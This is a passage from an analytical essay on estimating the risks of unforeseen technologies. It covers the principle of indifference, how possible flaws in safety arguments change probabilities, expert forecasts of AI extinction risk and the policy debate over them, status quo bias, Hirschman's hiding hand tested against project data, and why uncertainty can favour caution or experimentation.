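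Cowen did not commit to any of these arguments. He seems to have been more concerned that people talk themselves into believing in disaster through long chains of reasoning, which is a fair worry. Anyone who shares it should trust such reasoning less and move back towards what they thought before hearing it. But Cowen did not say what that earlier view was, and Alexander complains that "distant possibility" could mean 1 percent, 10 percent or even 33 percent.

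### Why total ignorance does not mean 50 percent

Alexander ends by proposing that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50 percent. Anyone who gives a different number is relying on more than uncertainty and has to make a specific case for it.

The rule contradicts itself as soon as we ask a second question, even though it looks fair to treat "yes" and "no" alike. If I know nothing about bloxors, I should also give 50 percent to "bloxors are dark greeblic". Together the two answers imply that bloxors cannot be light greeblic, which I have no reason to believe. The problem is worse with the starship, where "the aliens will kill us all", "the aliens will enslave us" and "the aliens will ignore us" would each get 50 percent. At most one of these can come true, but their probabilities add up to 150 percent.

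Philosophers call the general idea the principle of indifference. Under this principle, people who have no reason to think one possibility more likely than another should treat them as equally likely. The answer depends on how they divide up the possibilities. If the possibilities are that the starship kills everyone or doesn't, the chance of extinction is a half. If they are that it kills everyone, some people or nobody, the chance is a third. With Alexander's list of a hundred outcomes, it is 1 percent. A reader of AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter on AI policy, pointed out that most arrangements of atoms are not human beings. If every arrangement is equally likely, extinction is almost certain.

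Finer divisions do not cure the problem, and it also affects dates. Suppose we know only that scientists working on a dangerous invention will need between 1 and 100 years to finish it. If every length of time in that range is equally likely, the chance that they finish within ten years is

(10 − 1)/(100 − 1) ≈ 9 percent.

We could equally well describe our ignorance in terms of their speed. They will complete between one hundredth of the work and all of it in a year, and will finish within ten years if they complete at least a tenth of it a year. If every speed is equally likely, the chance is

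(1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.01) ≈ 91 percent.

The two descriptions contain exactly the same information, so ignorance by itself cannot tell us which answer is right.

Dividing probability equally among the outcomes works for dice and lotteries because we know that a die is symmetrical and that the organisers of a lottery mix the balls. We have no comparable knowledge of how an unforeseen invention might turn out. Alexander is right that ignorance alone does not justify a low probability of catastrophe, but nor does it justify 50 percent, so anyone who starts there also needs to make a specific case.

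### What to believe when an argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offered a more useful way to deal with uncertainty. They were writing about safety reports for particle accelerators. When such a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they argue, it gives only the chance of a catastrophe if the reasoning in the report is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

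P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. The chance of the catastrophe is a weighted average of its chance if the argument is sound and its chance if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a careful report gives one in a billion, there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and in that case the chance of a catastrophe is also one in a thousand. Then

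P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of this comes from the possibility of a mistake. Rees thought the public might demand assurance that a dangerous experiment had less than a one in a billion chance of ending the world, and the formula shows why physicists would find it so hard to give one.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff have every reason to be careful, yet make dosing errors about 1 or 2 percent of the time.

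An argument can fail even if its arithmetic is correct. The physicists who underestimated the Castle Bravo bomb had an adequate theory but left a reaction out of their model. Lord Kelvin had a worse problem when he calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. He did not allow for the heat from radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered, so checking his sums would not have revealed the error. The unpredictability of science is therefore a reason to doubt safety arguments as well as warnings, since either may depend on a theory that a later discovery overturns.

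Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the fear that accelerators might produce strangelets. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, physicists had calculated that the chance of a disaster was below two in a billion per year. The calculation took about thirty steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk. The argument did contain a flaw, because the physicists had inferred from the Earth's survival that natural collisions were harmless without allowing for survivor bias. Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected the argument and found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean that the danger is large.

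For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which had yet to start, Ord and colleagues worked backwards. They supposed that society would accept an expected loss of at most 1,000 lives. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the chance of destroying it would have to be below

1,000/6,500,000,000 ≈ 0.00000015.

If only one such safety argument in ten thousand is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent. They thought it would be bold to assume a figure that low without further argument. A physicist might reply that 0.15 percent is absurdly high for an event that nobody has a positive reason to expect. Rechecking the safety report can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about what to believe if the report is wrong.

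Very small estimates are the most vulnerable to flaws in the reasoning behind them. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists who assessed the risk of black holes at the collider, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10^−40. If the chance of a flaw were one in a trillion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a trillion, the combined probability would be 10^−24, which is ten million billion times larger than 10^−40.

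Researchers can lower the risk of error by giving several independent arguments. Mangano and his colleague Steven Giddings argued that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. They added that any that did not evaporate would probably carry an electric charge, which would make their effects on stars visible, and that the survival of dense stars ruled out any that could swallow the Earth quickly. If each of three arguments has a one in a hundred chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But a discovery that overturned the physics they share could undermine all three, so the true chance is probably higher.

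Critics have objected that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and we should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, the 10 percent chance that they are right raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

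### The same formula for forecasts of doom

A possible flaw raises an extremely low estimate because almost any alternative would be higher. Ord and colleagues note that it lowers an extremely high one for the same reason. Suppose a detailed argument implies a 90 percent chance that some technology will destroy civilization. A listener thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and without it she would put the danger at 5 percent. Her credence should be

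0.9 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.56, or 56 percent.

The 5 percent is her fallback estimate, the probability she returns to when she sets a specific argument aside. (In practice she should also consider what other arguments remain if this one fails.) Here is how her credence changes with the fallback estimate and with her distrust of the argument:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Fallback 1% | Fallback 5% | Fallback 50% |
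|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 82% | 86% |
| 40% | 54% | 56% | 74% |
| 90% | 10% | 14% | 54% |

The less she trusts the argument, the more her final probability depends on her fallback estimate. Someone who believes that nobody can foresee the effects of technology should distrust all detailed forecasts, so she belongs in the bottom row, where she thinks the argument is almost certainly flawed and her fallback estimate matters most. Whether she ends up at 10 percent or 54 percent depends on that estimate, which her belief in unpredictability does not determine. Cowen and Alexander could therefore agree completely about how little anyone can predict and still disagree about the danger.

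Alexander's earlier post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* shows why the probability we should fall back on when a model is wrong differs from case to case. If a model gives an election candidate a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning and we find the model is faulty, we go back towards 50 percent, because there are two serious candidates. If Bob enters a lottery with a billion players, his chance of winning is one in a billion, and it stays there even if we have misunderstood how the lottery works, because we have no reason to think a mistake would favour him. People who fear a new technology tend to treat catastrophe like a win for one of the two candidates, and so fall back towards 50 percent, while people who don't fear it treat catastrophe like a win for Bob, and so keep its probability very low.

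Estimates of the same danger can differ greatly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants, all experts in the field, gave a 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent, about 170 times lower.

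There is no detailed argument to assess for dangers that nobody has foreseen, so Ord's estimate of one in thirty is little more than a fallback. It could still be right, but someone with a different general view of how inventions turn out has almost no reason to adopt it.

### Whether governments should use such numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can count similar past cases, as a car insurer does, but nothing in the past is much like extinction caused by AI. She can calculate from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but nobody has such a theory for technology and politics.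 Or she can ask people to trust her judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

They support this with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, but a quarter of them said 12 percent or more and another quarter said 0.25 percent or less. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

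A good record on other questions does not show whom to believe. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is one in a million and a forecaster always says 1 percent. If we score her by squaring the difference between her forecast and the outcome, she does worse on average than a perfect forecaster by only

(0.01 − 0.000001)² ≈ 0.0001

per question, and luck on everyday questions easily hides so small a gap. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is just as good except that she never goes below 1 percent. They calculate that it would take about a trillion questions to be reasonably sure of telling the two apart by this method, or a hundred million with a scoring rule based on logarithms. The logarithmic rule also punishes anyone who gives a zero chance to something that then happens with an infinite penalty, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to round up. Narayanan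 and Kapoor add that people who worry about AI are more likely than others to take up AI research or forecasting.

They do not object to such forecasts as research or as a guide for private companies. But they argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. So they want governments to refuse to restrict AI development, and to adopt policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They also say that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk.

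In a comment on AI as Normal Technology, one reader asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions were unnecessary if nobody could estimate the danger. Another reader, who put the risk of extinction at perhaps one in 10,000, still thought the essay's argument was insufficient. This reader argued that if we learned for certain that aliens would arrive in twenty years, it would be foolish not to prepare, even though we would have no similar cases and hardly any theory to guide us.

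In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they leave aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because the people calling for restrictions must justify their numbers. This principle about the burden of proof may be a good one for a free society, but we cannot use it to decide what to believe. Nor can it support their claim that restrictions would make things worse, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented situation. They promised to defend that claim separately. If they succeed, they will have shown that some forecasts in this area are good enough to guide policy.

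In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, defends giving probabilities to unique events and argues that these can be useful to governments. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives a reason, using the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 as an example. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Risk managers routinely have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement, and have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options.

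Even if these numbers were accurate, there would be another problem with using them. To judge what a precaution is worth, we need to know the risk if nobody acts. Astronomers can calculate that for asteroids. In another comment on AI as Normal Technology, a reader pointed out that it is hard to say what "nobody acts" would mean for AI, since companies try to make their products controllable anyway. Ord's one in six already allows for people's efforts to protect themselves as the dangers grow, so it is a poor measure of what those efforts are worth.

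How much the unreliability matters depends on the price of the precaution. Suppose a measure would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. If the measure costs $1 billion, it pays for itself when the chance of the disaster is above

$1 billion/(0.5 × $10 trillion) = 0.02 percent.

Both the worried experts and the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project put the risk well above that, so on these figures they could agree on the measure without settling their dispute. If the measure cost $100 billion, the threshold would rise to 2 percent and they would disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this problem by preferring policies that are worthwhile at any level of risk. But as one of their readers pointed out, preparing for one possible future often leaves people worse off in another, and a government that has to choose which future to prepare for is judging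 which is more likely, even if it states no number.

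## Whether surprises are more often bad than good

We can't infer from the unpredictability of future inventions that good and bad surprises will roughly balance, any more than we can infer that a catastrophe is 50 percent likely. Remedies could be just as hard to foresee as threats and still be rarer. People often assume such a balance when they dismiss worries about future inventions on the grounds that surprises can be good as well as bad.

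Size matters as well as number. Suppose 70 percent of surprises each do £1 million of good and the other 30 percent each do £4 million of harm. The average surprise is then worth

0.7 × £1 million − 0.3 × £4 million = −£0.5 million,

so surprises do harm on balance even though most of them are good.

### Breaking and building

One reason to expect more bad surprises than good ones is that breaking things is easier than making them. *On the prospects of longtermism*, by the philosophers Persson and Savulescu, points out that a living body or an ecosystem works only while many parts work together, so damage to one part can stop the whole. Almost any driver could kill a crowd of people today, but hardly anyone could save as many lives single-handed. Someone who stops a bomber might, but only because another person has planted a bomb. Damage also tends to last. A killer has to act only once,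 whereas people need food, shelter and medicine for as long as they live. Persson and Savulescu conclude that the accidental effects of powerful technology are much more likely to be bad than good.

The statistician Ronald Fisher gave a similar idea a mathematical form in 1930, when he asked how often a random mutation improves an organism. He imagined the organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its *n* features, at a distance *d* from the best possible point. A random change of size *r* then brings it closer to the best point with a probability of about

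Φ(−*r*√*n*/(2*d*)),

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below *x*. For an organism with 100 features, a change 2 percent as large as the distance to the best point has a 46 percent chance of helping. If the change is 20 percent as large, the chance is 16 percent, and at 40 percent it is only about 2 percent. So small random changes help almost as often as they harm, but large ones nearly always harm, and the odds get worse as the number of features grows.

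The odds also depend on how good things already are. If the organism were three times as far from its best point, the change with a 16 percent chance of helping would instead have a 37 percent chance. Nobody can measure how far a society is from its best state, so the formula can't give the probability that an invention will help. But it suggests that people who expect most surprises to be bad are assuming either that the surprises will be large or that the present is already quite good.

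Persson and Savulescu overstate the difference when they claim that people can do enormous harm with weapons of mass destruction but have no equipment that could do comparable good. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, several times as many as the Second World War, and vaccination ended it. Great harm and great good differ more in how quickly they can be done and how many people have to cooperate. The final campaign against smallpox took ten years and needed health workers in dozens of countries, while a few people could start a nuclear war in minutes.

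### What selection can and cannot do

Although most mutations that have any effect are harmful, evolution has produced organisms that work very well, because natural selection keeps the rare improvements. People also select among inventions, and they can do it on purpose, for example by dropping a medicine that makes patients worse and copying one that cures them.

Suppose that of ten inventions, nine each do £1 million of harm a year and the tenth does £1 million of good a year. If people used all ten for twenty years, they would lose £180 million and gain £20 million. If they withdrew each harmful invention after one year, they would lose only £9 million and still gain £20 million, so they would be £11 million better off even though nine of the ten surprises were bad. But if they could not withdraw one of the nine, it alone would cost them £20 million over the twenty years. Their losses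 would rise to £28 million, and they would be £8 million worse off.

So selection protects people only if they notice a harm while they can still undo it. People took more than forty years to notice that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. Selection offers no protection against an invention that causes ruin the first time anyone uses it.

It also matters who chooses. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do evil for its own sake, which he takes as a reason for optimism about the long-term future. Persson and Savulescu accept his claim about motives but not the optimism. People favour themselves and those close to them, and may do others great harm for a smaller benefit to their own side. States choose weapons for their power to destroy, and having them may make each state safer while putting all states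 together in more danger. In an earlier exchange with the philosopher John Harris, Persson and Savulescu concluded that moral education is probably not enough to prevent disaster, and that people should also seek biological means to make themselves more moral.

Both sides can find so many examples because some surprises are unforeseen effects and others are unforeseen uses. An unforeseen effect, such as ozone loss, happens to people whether they want it or not, so the argument about breaking and building applies to it. An unforeseen use, such as eye surgery with a laser, is an opportunity that people can ignore. Unforeseen uses would therefore be almost entirely good if everyone had to agree before anyone tried them, but anyone who can afford a new use can try it, including members of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, the few people who would destroy civilization if they could.

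### The reversal test

People may overrate the danger of change because they prefer what they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) calls this status quo bias and cites a survey of California electricity customers as one piece of evidence for it. Researchers asked two groups of customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other, to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with the reliable supply, 60.2 percent preferred to keep it, and only 5.7 percent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of the customers with the unreliable supply, 58.3 percent preferred to keep it, and 5.8 percent would pay more for the better service.

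Part of the explanation may be that people care more about losses than about gains of the same size. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When told that one programme was certain to save 200 people, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble, but only 22 percent did when told that 400 people would die under the same programme. Most changes bring both gains and losses, so people who give extra weight to losses will tend to reject changes that would do more good than harm.

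Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. Someone who thinks that raising some quantity would have bad consequences overall, and that lowering it would too, has to explain why the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. Most levels are not the best available, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were. If the person has no explanation, we have reason to suspect this bias.

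Bostrom and Ord's test, which they applied to human intelligence, works equally well for research funding. Suppose a citizen believes that doubling the biology budget would lead to too many dangerous surprises. If she also opposes halving it, she needs a reason to think the present budget is about right. If she would gladly halve it, she passes the test, though she may still be mistaken. The test therefore cannot be used to show bias in Bill Joy, who wanted researchers to give up the dangerous lines of work.

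Bostrom and Ord allow four kinds of answer to the test:

- Evolution may already have found the best level. The size of the human heart relative to the body is probably about right, because natural selection would have removed a worse ratio. This argument fails where conditions have changed. A taste for sugar helped people when food was scarce, but now it makes them ill.
- The change itself may cost too much. The metric system is better than American units, but the United States might reasonably decide that switching is not worth the trouble.
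- The possible losses may be much larger than the possible gains.
- Some people hold that we have moral reasons only to benefit those who exist already or will exist whatever we do. On that view, better lives for a different set of people may not count in favour of a change.

To deal with the harm that change itself can cause, Bostrom and Ord add a second thought experiment. A poison gets into the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain, so people take a gene therapy that restores their intelligence to its old level. Years later the poison disappears, but the therapy is permanent, so people will become cleverer than they ever were. Hardly anyone would want to put poison back in the water to prevent this. Anyone who is happy to let it happen should not object to using the therapy to reach the same level of intelligence if there had never been any poison.

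The answer about possible losses matters most for unforeseen inventions. Bostrom and Ord warn that uncertainty alone does not support that answer, because the consequences may also turn out far better than anyone expected. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans with brains about a third the size of ours, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen medicine, literature or music. The example is a good reply to people who count only the dangers they can imagine. But the tribe could not have foreseen nuclear weapons either, and the benefits of intelligence went to a different species.

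Bostrom and Ord also say that their test is less decisive for very large changes. It is much easier to believe that a huge jump in either direction would overshoot the best level than that a society is exactly at that level now. Fisher's formula gives a similar result. Many of the inventions that worry Rees would be new in kind and have very large effects, so the test cannot show that fear of them is mere bias.

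### Whether forecasts are too gloomy

Deutsch thinks forecasts are usually too pessimistic. In a 2011 talk to the Oxford Transhumanists, a group interested in enhancing human beings, he said that when people use current knowledge to predict what nobody can know yet, their predictions will be "biased towards bad outcomes" (discussed on the forum LessWrong in *david deutsch on how to think about the future*). A forecaster can list many unsolved problems but not the discoveries that will solve them, so her forecast leaves out the solutions.

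One reader of the LessWrong post answered that it is "inconsistent to expect the future to be better than one expects". If a forecaster knows that her estimates are too gloomy, she should correct them until she no longer knows in which direction they are wrong. Suppose she puts the chance of a severe water shortage at 40 percent, and then learns that people have averted half of all such shortages by means no forecaster had foreseen. She should lower her estimate to 20 percent. She can do this without knowing what the solution will be, by giving a probability to "some invention that does away with the problem".

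Deutsch could reply that he was describing how people actually forecast, not the best forecast anyone could make. We can know that a bathroom scale reads too low without knowing by how much, but then we can't correct the reading. Deutsch can't correct the forecasts either, because he denies that anyone can put a probability on future discoveries. So he can say that forecasters have left something out, but not that the future looks good once they have allowed for it.

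New knowledge also brings new problems, and forecasters leave those out too. Someone in 1930 who predicted the future of refrigeration from the chemistry of the day would have missed both the ozone hole caused by CFCs and the substitutes that replaced them. Suppose a forecaster knows of ten serious problems and expects all ten to last, but later discoveries solve six of them. If the same discoveries create three new problems, seven remain and she was too pessimistic. If they create eight, twelve remain and she was too optimistic. Deutsch needs to show that discoveries solve more problems than they create, or that the problems they solve are worse than the new ones. He may be right, since far fewer children now die of infectious disease than in 1900, but that is evidence from the record of progress and doesn't follow from the logic of prediction.

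Some of Deutsch's own remarks count against the idea that forecasts have a built-in bias toward pessimism. He told Walker that nineteenth-century writers who speculated about the future were more likely to overestimate progress than to underestimate it. In the twentieth century, he thinks, a rigid pessimism took hold, and people took only negative predictions seriously. He blames this on mistaken ideas that became established in universities and government, such as the belief that radical improvement is hubris. But forecasters in both centuries had to work from the knowledge of their own day. If that made people pessimistic, Jules Verne's contemporaries should have been pessimistic too. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for the year 2000 also count against a built-in bias, because they were mostly too hopeful about technology.

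Cowen offers a different explanation, that destruction is easier to describe than success. A writer who explains how a transformed society might work has to show how its parts would fit together, but describing its end takes little explanation. Cowen thinks that people who reason about the future from scratch therefore become more pessimistic the longer they talk about it. Bostrom and Ord similarly suggest that the dangers of enhancing intelligence may be easier to picture than the benefits.

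Cowen's reason is that "it is easier to destroy than create", and Persson and Savulescu expect harm for the same reason. This fact makes disasters easier both to imagine and to cause. A listener should not become more afraid just because a disaster story is vivid or often repeated, but she has good reason to be afraid if it is vivid because a single person really could cause the disaster. Cowen's warning is most useful against long arguments that add detail without adding evidence.

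### Hirschman's hiding hand

Claims that people will find ways out of unforeseen trouble are hard to test on inventions, because hardly anyone writes down in advance what an invention will cost and achieve. They are easier to test on dams and railways, because the builders do make such forecasts. In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), the economist Albert Hirschman drew on eleven development projects, most of them in infrastructure, to describe what he called the hiding hand. In his account, planners underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ability to solve problems. They would never have started if they had foreseen the difficulties, but once committed they find solutions, and the project often turns out as well as they had hoped or better.

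One of Hirschman's favourite examples was the Karnaphuli paper mill in what was then East Pakistan, which made its pulp from bamboo from the nearby hills. Soon after the mill opened, the bamboo unexpectedly flowered and died. The managers found bamboo elsewhere and began looking for other plants to use. Hirschman concluded that the crisis had left the mill better off, because it no longer depended on one source.

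Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested Hirschman's idea on 2,062 large projects in 104 countries from 1927 to 2013. They compared each project's actual construction cost, adjusted for inflation, with the estimate at the time of the decision to build. For benefits, they compared actual with expected use, such as traffic or electricity generated, normally in the first year. If Hirschman was right, benefits should typically exceed their forecast by a larger percentage than costs do.

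On average, costs were 39 percent above the forecast and benefits were 10 percent below it. Data on both costs and benefits existed for only 327 of the projects. Benefits beat their forecast by more than costs did in 22 percent of these, and failed to in the other 78 percent. Here are the results for some of the main types:

| Type of project | Average cost against forecast | Average use against forecast | Share that fit Hirschman's pattern |
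|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | +96% | −11% | 18% |
| Rail | +40% | −34% | 17% |
| Power plants | +36% | −6% | 26% |
| Bridges | +32% | −4% | 38% |
| Roads | +24% | −4% | 25% |

Some projects fit Hirschman's account well. Denmark's Great Belt bridge cost 45 percent more than planned, but its benefits were 90 percent higher than planned. Hirschman also expected planners to learn from experience and take on risks more realistically. But Flyvbjerg and Sunstein found no clear fall in cost overruns over the decades, and in their larger sample the shortfall in benefits grew by about half a percent a year.

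The test compares percentages, so it can count a project against Hirschman even when the project's net gain is larger than planned. Suppose a bridge is expected to cost £100 million and bring £300 million of benefits, for a net gain of £200 million. If its cost rises by 50 percent and its benefits by 20 percent, the net gain is £360 million − £150 million = £210 million. This weakness cannot explain the overall result, because average benefits fell short. A surprise can also be bad without making the project a mistake. With the average cost overrun and benefit shortfall, the same bridge would still gain £270 million − £139 million = £131 million.

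*Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg, 2018) answers other objections from Hirschman's defenders. Philipp Lepenies denied that the hiding hand was a testable theory. Flyvbjerg replies that Hirschman said people "typically" behave this way, which is a claim about how often they do. Lavagnon Ika called the test a straw man because it left out the difficulties people met and their ability to solve them. Flyvbjerg replies that both affect the final costs and benefits, so the test already includes them.

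Ika and Graham Room also objected that a project can have wider and later benefits that first-year traffic does not measure. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein report that projects with a poor first year tend to do poorly afterwards as well. On wider benefits, Flyvbjerg cites a review of transport projects by Roger Vickerman, who found that where such benefits exist they typically add 10 to 20 percent. Even if we add 20 percent to the actual benefits and nothing to the forecast, average benefits rise only to 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times the forecast, while average costs are 1.39 times theirs. But neither answer covers what engineers learn on a failed project and use on the next one, which may be where ingenuity helps most.

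Ika reached the opposite result by asking World Bank supervisors to recall a project they knew and rate its performance on a seven-point scale. Among 161 projects, Hirschman's pattern was four times as common as the combination of high costs and poor benefits, which appeared in 3 percent. Flyvbjerg objects that people remember their projects as more successful than they were. Ika also counted ratings of 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success, so random answers would have produced successes 57 percent of the time. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's measured costs and usage are better evidence than these memories. Even the paper mill counts against Hirschman, since Ika himself calls it a disastrous failure.

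### How far projects resemble inventions

Bad luck only partly explains the bad results for dams and railways. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein think that some planners deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits to win approval, and that others sincerely believe what suits them. Even if planners were honest, disappointment would be common, because officials who choose the scheme with the highest estimated value from ten equally good ones will probably choose one whose estimate is too high. The direction of a forecasting error therefore depends partly on who makes the forecast and how others use it. Unlike a project's promoter, a campaigner against a technology may gain by making it look dangerous.

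In regulation, by contrast, good and bad surprises seem about equally common. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein report that the few, small studies of American regulators' forecasts found many errors but no consistent bias in either direction. Companies facing a new rule sometimes invent a cheaper way to comply than anyone had expected, much as Deutsch would predict. In other cases, regulators were too optimistic about costs or benefits.

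Inventions also differ from construction projects in the range of their effects. A bridge can carry only so many cars, and if it fails most of the loss is local, but people all over the world can copy an invention. Eighty out of a hundred inventions might disappoint their backers, while one vaccine among the rest does more good than all the failures do harm. Or one weapon might do more harm than ninety-nine successful inventions do good. We cannot learn which is more likely by counting how often projects disappoint.

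An invention is also usually easier to abandon early than a large construction project. A company can drop a drug after a trial on a few hundred patients, but a government that has dug half a tunnel will probably finish it. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's results are therefore most relevant to technologies that people have to build on a large scale before they know how well they work, such as a new type of nuclear power station. Anyone who expects ingenuity to rescue such a project is relying on something that happened in about one project in five.

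## When uncertainty favours caution and when it favours going ahead

Even if a new technology is as likely to turn out better than expected as worse, uncertainty about it can be a reason for caution or for going ahead. Which one depends on how fast the harm grows as things get worse, and on whether people can stop once they have started.

### Harm that grows faster than its cause

Take a harm that equals the square of people's exposure to some danger. An exposure of exactly 3 does 3² = 9 units of damage. An even chance of 1 or 5 is the same exposure on average, but the average damage is

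(1² + 5²)/2 = 13.

The good outcome saves 8 units and the bad one adds 16. Whenever each extra unit of exposure does more damage than the last, uncertainty about the exposure raises the average damage, even if the average exposure stays the same. This is an instance of a general mathematical rule called Jensen's inequality.

Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, applied this rule to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles from its pre-industrial level. The evidence pointed to about 3°C, with a likely range from 2 to 4.5°C. Their simulations kept average warming at 3°C, varied the spread around it, and set damage equal to the square of the warming. Raising the standard deviation from 0.5°C to 2.5°C increased the average damage from 9.27 to 14.83 and the chance of more than 5°C of warming from 0.06 percent to 14.5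 percent.

Economists widely agree that climate damage rises faster and faster as the world warms, though nobody thinks it is exactly the square of warming. One formula that the economist William Nordhaus has favoured gives a slight gain at 1 degree of warming, a loss of about 1.8 percent of world output at 3 degrees and a loss of 6.5 percent at 5 degrees. An even chance of 1 or 5 degrees would then mean an average loss of 3.2 percent, compared with 1.8 percent if warming were certain to be 3 degrees.

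If the sea rises by exactly half a metre, raising sea walls by half a metre keeps floods as rare as they were. Lewandowsky and colleagues report that if half a metre is instead the middle estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.36 metres, the walls must rise by about a metre to give the same protection. Each extra centimetre of sea level adds more floods than the last, so a rise above the estimate adds more floods than an equal shortfall would prevent.

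When the spread was widest in the earlier simulations, 63.5 percent of outcomes were below the average of 3 degrees, and 42.5 percent were below 2 degrees. Pleasant surprises were more common than unpleasant ones, but the unpleasant ones did enough damage to outweigh them. These results do not support the later statement in *Uncertainty as knowledge* (Lewandowsky, Ballard and Pancost, 2015) that climate surprises "are more likely to be calamitous than benign".

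The result also depends on keeping the average fixed. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change lowered the bottom of its likely range for climate sensitivity from 2 degrees to 1.5 and stopped giving 3 as its best estimate. Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser argue in *Climate Sensitivity Uncertainty* that this apparently good news may well be bad, because it means more uncertainty. If damage is the square of warming, an even chance of 2 or 4.5 degrees gives an average damage of 12.1. Lowering only the bottom to 1.5 reduces that to 11.3, so that change alone is good news. If the top also rises to 5, average warming is the same as in the first case, but average damage rises to 13.6.

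Disagreement among experts is a weaker reason for caution than uncertainty about the warming itself. Lewandowsky and colleagues point out that if experts disagree more while their average estimate stays the same, the true risk of passing some dangerous temperature is more likely to be high. It is also more likely to be low. If half the experts put the chance of disaster at zero and the other half at 40 percent, someone who trusts them equally should put it at 20 percent, so the expected damage is the same as if they had all said 20.

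Accelerating damage does not always make uncertainty very expensive, either. *Temperature variability implies greater economic damages from climate change* compares damage forecasts with and without natural temperature swings. Under very high emissions, it estimates total damages of $486 trillion without the swings. With them, the likely range runs from 13 percent below that figure to 16 percent above it, so it extends only slightly further towards higher damages than towards lower ones.

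For inventions that nobody has thought of, we have no average to hold fixed and no curve relating exposure to damage. We can sometimes judge that surprises are likely without knowing what they will be. Lewandowsky, Ballard and Pancost cite Wendy Parker and James Risbey, who argue that complex systems tend to produce surprises when they are pushed outside past conditions. This is a reason to expect surprises from a fast-changing civilization, but it is a reason for caution only if the harm from bad surprises grows faster than the benefit from good ones.

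### When people can abandon failures

Uncertainty has the opposite effect if people can keep the good outcomes and drop the bad ones. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. If adopting it is final, it is worth 0 on average. If people can instead try it at a cost of 1, find out which it is and drop it if it is bad, it is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 4.

Now suppose the stakes double, so that the technology is worth +20 or −20. Final adoption is still worth 0, but the trial is worth 0.5 × 20 − 1 = 9. The extra uncertainty more than doubles the trial's value because it increases the possible gain, while stopping after a bad trial still avoids the larger loss.

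Traders pay for the same advantage when they buy a call option, which is the right to buy a share later at a price agreed today. If the share price soars, the holder can still buy at the agreed price, and if it collapses, she loses only what she paid for the option. Options on shares whose prices vary widely therefore cost more than options on steadier ones.

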